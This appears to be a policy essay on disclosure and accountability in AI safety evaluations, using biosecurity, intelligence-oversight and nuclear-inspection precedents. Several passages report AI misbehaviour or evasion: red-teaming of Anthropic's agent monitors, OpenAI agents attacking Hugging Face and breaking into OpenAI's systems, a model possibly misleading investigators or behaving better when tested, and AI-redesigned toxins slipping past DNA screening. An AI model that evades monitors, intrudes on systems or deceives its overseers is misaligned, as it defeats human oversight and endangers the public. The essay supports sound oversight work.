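AISI was more secretive two years earlier. Under its former name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results. When it released its first results that May, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers learned that leading models had weak safeguards, but not which company had made each model. By 2026 AISI was naming models and reporting the number of attempts.

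The AI Security Institute says it still can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the institute's findings inform work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. So Britain has something close to a tiered system, although the institute decides what each audience gets.

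The United States moved in the other direction. In June, officials stopped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from publishing its assessments, but the center went on testing models and working with other agencies, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In effect, the government kept the restricted tiers and closed the public one. Officials ordered the halt, so a lack of staff doesn't explain it, although the center is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

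Politicians from both parties questioned the decision. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department for the specific justification.

A justification matters because a report can be withheld for reasons other than security, as an earlier American one apparently was. Participants in a test organised around the government's own AI risk guidelines found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems, but the government never published the finished report. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that people familiar with the matter said it was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, not to avoid helping attackers. An editor could have removed the 139 methods and published the rest. Tiers don't prevent this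 kind of suppression unless somebody has a duty to publish the public version.

### When alarming results get less publicity

The Forum lets the tier depend on the evaluation's result. If a model is found to lack a dangerous capability, some of the experts it cites think evaluators should publish more than usual. If the model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may keep most of the potentially harmful material private and publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk.

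The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for being more open about reassuring results. An evaluator who looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it has less hazardous material to reveal. Outsiders also need to check a claim of safety closely, since a company may rely on it to release the model. The reasons for holding back an alarming result are the information and attention hazards discussed earlier, especially when it points to a weakness the developer hasn't fixed.

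These are sensible reasons for treating the details differently. But the Forum also allows disclosure of the main finding and the model's name to depend on the result, which can distort what the public believes. Suppose evaluators complete 20 studies, ten alarming and ten reassuring, but publish only four of the alarming ones and nine of the reassuring ones.

| | Alarming | Reassuring | Share alarming |
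|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Published | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Withheld | 6 | 1 | 86% |

Someone who reads every published study will think that fewer than a third of the results are alarming, when the true figure is half. Checking the studies more carefully won't correct her estimate, because every one of them may be accurate.

A public register, in which evaluators had to enter each study before they saw any results, would help readers by showing that seven studies were missing. Readers could then work out that the true share of alarming results was between 20 per cent (4 in 20, if all seven were reassuring) and 55 per cent (11 in 20, if all seven were alarming). But the register would also weaken the secrecy. Six of the seven withheld studies are alarming, so a reader who knew which results evaluators tend to withhold could guess the result of a missing one. Since readers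 could infer much of a withheld study's headline result anyway, evaluators might as well publish it.

Publishing every headline while keeping the evidence for the alarming ones secret could create a bias in the other direction. Suppose two of the ten reassuring headlines and two of the ten alarming ones are wrong. Outside scientists can correct the two errors in the reassuring studies, which they can read in full, but not the two in the alarming studies. The public then sees twelve alarming results and eight reassuring ones, when the correct count is ten of each. A company that wanted to advertise its model's power, or an evaluator that wanted attention, could also exaggerate a danger with little fear of correction. The trusted tier therefore needs people with the skill and motive to challenge alarming results, too.

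Evaluators could avoid much of the distortion by deciding what they will publish before they know the result. AISI already writes and reviews draft reports before it starts testing a model. It could decide the form of the public summary at the same stage, and later remove only passages that turn out to be hazardous. It could tell readers about any removal with a notice of the kind Navaie proposes.

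### Bird flu and the missing middle tier

In 2011, biologists hurriedly tried to create a middle tier. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

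In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it would develop a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need, so the plan was effectively tiered disclosure.

The restricted tier never came into use. Whoever ran it would have had to decide quickly which laboratories, in which countries, should receive the information. Scientists tracking bird flu in Asia and elsewhere wanted to know which mutations to look for, and Swire thinks secrecy works worst when defenders are scattered like this. American law was another obstacle, because export controls can apply when someone shares unpublished technical information with foreigners, but generally not to published research. Freedom-of-information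 law also made it uncertain whether the government could keep the details secret if it held them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that restricted sharing could not be arranged in time to be useful, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main parts of Fouchier's. The lack of a workable system was one of several reasons. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how the mutations could help with surveillance, and the government had just adopted a new policy for reviewing risky research.

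It is therefore impossible to know how the board would have voted with a restricted tier available. Without one, it had to choose between giving everyone the details and withholding them from the many defenders who wanted them. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June. Dutch officials had made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he submitted the final manuscript.

An AI evaluator could face the same choice with less time, if a model were due for release in days. The admission rules, secure storage and legal agreements would therefore have to be in place before anyone made the finding.

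### A restricted tier that opened

Those arrangements were ready when a study of protein design was published in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for genes that code for toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. Wittmann and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft, tested whether AI could help someone get past this screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) describes how they used openly available AI software to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The variants were meant to keep their harmful function while looking unfamiliar to the screening software, and many got through.

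Before going public, the researchers warned the people who make and use the software, and some of them joined the study, including James Diggans of Twist Bioscience. After the developers improved their software, it still missed about 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many would have been harmful.

The paper gives the public its main finding, an outline of the methods and a description of the remaining gap. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review each request for IBBIS, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into several levels of hazard,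 and approval for one level doesn't give access to all of them. Under the arrangement, material can be released when it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave money to keep the service running.

This case was easier than bird flu because the defenders were mostly a small number of known companies that could repair their software, and readers could understand the warning without the sequences. Having a private organisation hold the data also avoided some of the difficulties a government archive would have had with freedom-of-information requests. AI evaluators could copy the arrangement most easily for dangerous wordings and test questions, which can also be separated from a report's argument.

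The arrangement shows that a leading journal will accept a paper whose sensitive data only vetted people can see. It is less clear whether IBBIS chooses those people well. One of its staff co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of the research whose data it controls. If IBBIS regularly published how many people apply, how many it refuses and why, others could judge its decisions without seeing the sensitive data. The figures would also show whether it admits only scientists who build screening tools, or public-interest groups as well that want to check whether the tools improved.

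## Can a reviewer bound to secrecy still answer to the public?

Researchers who get access to restricted data from IBBIS can check the protein study, but they have promised not to share what they see. A confidential reviewer of an AI developer is in the same position. When she says a company's safeguards work, the public can't check her claim and has to decide whether to trust her.

A reviewer's favourable report is more credible if she would also have reported bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in five has a serious hidden fault, and a reviewer publishes a report saying she found none. If she would have found and reported 90 per cent of such faults, the chance that this developer has one falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If she would have found and reported only half, it falls to about 11 per cent. Both reports could have the same wording, so readers need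 to know what the reviewer could see, who could edit her text and what she stood to lose by being blunt.

Most of the evidence on how this works in AI comes from METR, which worked inside two leading developers in 2026 and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

An embedded assessment is a review done inside a developer by outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier developer. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses internally.

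METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) calls the tester's access substantial and says Anthropic's staff answered questions throughout. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6.

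The tester's full 26-page report went to Anthropic. Some of METR's staff got a redacted version, so even the tester's colleagues had to take part of it on trust. Two months later, METR published more in its *Frontier Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had fixed one gap within a day of hearing about it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR also left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

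The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. The day before they arrived, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs, and they got about half of it. They received roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned repairs.

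METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how a reviewer can test whether a company has withheld evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger one. They then took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript of each sender. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had removed a large batch of transcripts, many of the messages would have had no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check can't rule out deception, but deceiving the investigators would have required altering both consistently.

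The investigators could not read everything they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A second team could repeat the analysis with a different model, but only if OpenAI gave that team the transcripts.

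OpenAI had agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. The first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

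That statement covers redactions, but OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies. Its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

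The footnote is candid, and it also supports the critics' main objection. METR took no payment from OpenAI. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but it needed them for the investigation and couldn't spend the credit on salaries. It does depend on OpenAI for access, and a company can stop inviting a reviewer without giving a reason. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

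### Checking somebody else's redactions

METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic itself wrote and redacted. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, so METR could tell whether a redaction label such as "public safety" was true, which readers of a redacted report usually can't do. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. METR asked what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. Only a few mattered to its assessment, mainly an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR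 thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure but persuaded the company to tell readers that METR had seen it.

METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It published the questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, but could not publish the answers. Readers can at least judge whether METR asked the right questions.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), corrects two of the labels Anthropic gave to five redacted passages in its report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages "intellectual property protection". METR said that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought the label on the fifth, "public safety", should also have mentioned operational security. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information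 in one passage with little downside.

These complaints are minor, and even a friendly reviewer might have made them. The rest of the review is better evidence of independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible", but it published two major objections to Anthropic's argument. One was that the model may notice when it is being tested and behave better. The other was that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do unaided was a small survey of its own employees. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without serious trouble. Readers can weigh all of this without seeing the redacted passages.

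METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in its public report other information that it had shared only in private messages. Some of this information changed METR's mind. For instance, METR downgraded one gap in the evidence from significant to minor after Anthropic privately explained more about how it had checked its training tasks. METR told readers about the change and added that an automated check had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. Without such disclosure, a company could satisfy its reviewer in private and leave the public report as weak as before.

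Changes between drafts raise a similar difficulty. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, which is a good result of confidential review. But readers can't tell how many issues were removed because Anthropic improved the report and how many because it persuaded METR to drop them. METR could publish the original list with a brief note on how each issue was resolved.

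The text may also change after the reviewer has approved it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR promised to publish a further review if Anthropic's final public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

### How much should the public get to read?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, Anthropic on a continuing basis. The terms matter more now, because pilots with generous exceptions could become the normal arrangement. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public reporting:

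| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the review took place | The company faces no public pressure to act |
| A statement | The company, the purpose and the dates | People may assume the company passed |
| A summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | There is more to redact and to argue about |

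Charnock and colleagues, including Markus Anderljung, recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Anderljung's 2024 scheme with Kolt left out the public. He may not have changed his mind, since the two proposals cover different kinds of reporting, but the newer one would give outsiders much more information.

The paper's main rule gives the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad. It also requires the evaluator to keep editorial control and to tell readers whether any redaction is material to her conclusions. The OpenAI report met that last requirement fairly well, but OpenAI's right to redact was too broad, because it could remove anything that wasn't already public.

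Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's monitoring missed half of her test attacks, and explains how the attacks worked. Under the rule, the developer could remove the explanation but not the figure. If both sides agreed that the figure would also help an attacker, the evaluator would have to say that something important to her conclusion was missing. Readers would then know not to assume that she had found no problems. The weak point is that the evaluator who agreed to the redaction also decides whether it is important enough to disclose.

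A lot depends on how narrow the developer's right to redact is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Like Charnock and colleagues, he would not let them remove a finding because it is unfavourable. But almost any unfavourable finding about a product is commercially sensitive, since it may put customers off. The agreement should therefore limit "commercially sensitive" to information a competitor could copy or exploit.

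Some companies may want an exit clause that would let them block publication of a review, leaving the evaluator free to disclose only its purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could persuade reluctant companies to take part, but want guarantees that companies can't block findings. The clause would protect a company less than it might expect, because readers could guess that a blocked review was a bad one. But readers still wouldn't learn what went wrong or whether the company fixed it.

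Companies also worry about lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order that an evaluator's notes be handed over. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

### Who is allowed in?

Reviewers differ in how much they can see as well as in how much they can publish. In their earlier paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues define three levels:

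| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the whole model, train it further and receive comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

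If every report stated the level of access to the model, readers could tell whether "we found no dangerous ability" came from a few days of questions or a full examination. But at Anthropic, METR mostly examined the systems around the model, which these levels don't cover, so an embedded assessment would need another label.

Deeper access also makes a leak more damaging. A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, consulted 39 experts about this, with funding from Google. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate six types of access against seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that persists. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

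The need-to-know principle is harder to apply to a reviewer than to an employee. An employee knows what her job requires, while a reviewer is partly looking for things that nobody has thought to show her. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose in the embedded-assessment paper that the developer grant any relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. The evaluator could also publish the number of refusals without revealing any secrets.

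The usual way to reduce the risk of leaks is to vet the reviewer and make her sign a confidentiality agreement. She may also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. A similar wait before joining the company she reviewed would make her less tempted to please a future employer. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they examined.

Vetting can also keep out critics. A company that decides who gets access can reject a researcher without saying why, even if she poses no security risk and has only campaigned against it. International nuclear inspection has this problem. Governments have to consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. In 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. AI companies could avoid suspicion that they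 are excluding critics by letting someone else do the vetting, on published security grounds and with a right of appeal.

### Older reviewers of secrets

The intelligence committees of the US Congress oversee spy agencies for voters who can't see the evidence. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but he couldn't say so without revealing classified information. In 2011 he had told the Senate, without giving details, that people would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers. Most people found out what he meant in June 2013, after Edward Snowden,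 a contractor, leaked classified documents about the program. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

The committee had access, and at least one member strongly objected, but this didn't help the public until somebody broke the secrecy rules. Wyden's warning failed because it left out the main finding. Since 1976 the Senate has had a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but it didn't use this procedure for the telephone records. An AI evaluator who may say only that she has "concerns" would be no more able to warn the public than Wyden was.

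In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, was told about a secret surveillance programme but could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope as proof that he had raised the problem. A civil-rights group could easily end up in his position if a developer gave access to one of the group's lawyers but not to an engineer who could advise her.

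In Britain, a special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who can see secret evidence and acts for someone in the closed part of his court case. Once she has read the evidence, she generally can't discuss the case with him without the court's permission. If the evidence puts him at a certain meeting, she can't simply ask him where he was that day.

In 2009 Britain's highest court partly corrected this in the case of a man known as AF. He was under a control order, which let the government restrict a terrorism suspect's movements without convicting him. The judges ruled that the government had to tell him enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate effectively, even if it wanted the material kept secret. The government later revoked the order instead of telling him more.

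The ruling set a minimum level of disclosure that secrecy could not override, and the AI agreements mostly lack one. A similar minimum for AI could include the reviewer's access, her main finding and any serious fault that the company has refused to repair. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed proceedings were inherently unfair even with the minimum in place, so it would be unwise to expect too much from one for AI.

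Nuclear inspectors can take a dispute to a body that can act on it, which the lawyers and senators could not do. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's laboratory analysis suggested that it had done so more than once. When North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two other sites, the agency's governing board reported it to the UN Security Council in April 1993. The public learned the main finding without receiving all of the agency's confidential data. The inspectors had done their job, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

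The inspectors had done much worse in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited declared nuclear facilities but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was at a site they were inspecting. They had been looking where the government had agreed they could. OpenAI set a reasonable scope for a quick investigation by METR, but a company that always sets the scope can keep an honest reviewer away from the worst problem.

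### What would make the reviewer more accountable?

One remedy is to have several reviewers with different loyalties. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of playing down a serious finding and a 1 per cent chance of leaking something. With three reviewers instead of one, the chance that all of them play down the finding falls from 30 per cent to 2.7 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. This works only if they decide independently, and three reviewers who all hope for another invitation from the same company may all play down the same finding.

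Charnock and colleagues want teams with differing viewpoints, from more than one organisation where necessary. The OpenAI investigation did this to a small extent by including someone from Redwood, although he was working under contract to METR. A stronger version would let a civil-rights group or a group of academics choose one of the members, and let that member bring a technical adviser. None of METR's published accounts describes a panel like that.

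Members who disagree should be able to publish a dissent. In 2014, for example, the Senate intelligence committee released a roughly 500-page summary of a much longer study of the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, and both the committee's Republican members and the CIA published their objections the same day. Most of the study stayed secret, but readers could see what people who had read the evidence disagreed about. METR's reviews already record its disagreements with Anthropic, but not whether METR's own reviewers disagreed with one another.

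Dissent also gives some protection against a reviewer whom the company has won over. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on other members of the reviewer's group to notice when this happened. Those members can't do so if the evidence is secret, but a second reviewer from a rival group who sees the same evidence could.

Escalation matters when a company hears the finding and does nothing. METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot doesn't describe a formal procedure for this. Charnock and colleagues would start with a named senior employee, then go to the board or another oversight body, and take only particularly serious or unresolved cases to the government. They expect this last step to be hard while reviews are voluntary, because companies may refuse to invite someone who could report them. An official might also receive the finding and keep it secret for reasons of his own. The evaluator could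 reduce that risk by publishing the date she escalated a concern, and later whether anyone had resolved it.

If the agreed route fails, an individual evaluator may have to go outside it. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve her whistleblowing rights and protect her from retaliation by the developer or by her own organisation, which might lose access to the developer because of what she said. California and Illinois protect certain staff of AI developers, but an evaluator employed by METR may not be covered. Her protection would then depend on her contract and on more general laws.

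Secrecy could also expire on a set date. METR released some details of the Anthropic weaknesses after two months, which shows that a short delay can be practical. But METR didn't promise a date in its March account, saying only that it was exploring ways to include more in later reports. An agreement could instead require a description of a weakness to be made public 90 days after the repair, unless the company gives the evaluator a specific reason to wait. The evaluator could then publish that the company had asked for more time. Trade secrets may need longer, and a laboratory remedy may never be safe to release.

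The remaining idea is to check a claim without trusting a person at all. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours, even though they look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If you were bluffing, you would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he has strong evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

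A developer could use the same kind of mathematics to prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the weights or the questions. An evaluator's test could also run on a developer's model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues caution in their external-access paper that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

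A company could use a simpler tool now by publishing a digital fingerprint of its unredacted report. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one word changes the code. Software makers already publish such codes so that customers can check their downloads. If a court or regulator obtained the full report years later, it could use the code to check whether the company had rewritten the report after an accident.

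These methods work for files and scores, but METR also relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and no proof can show that a person's explanation is honest.
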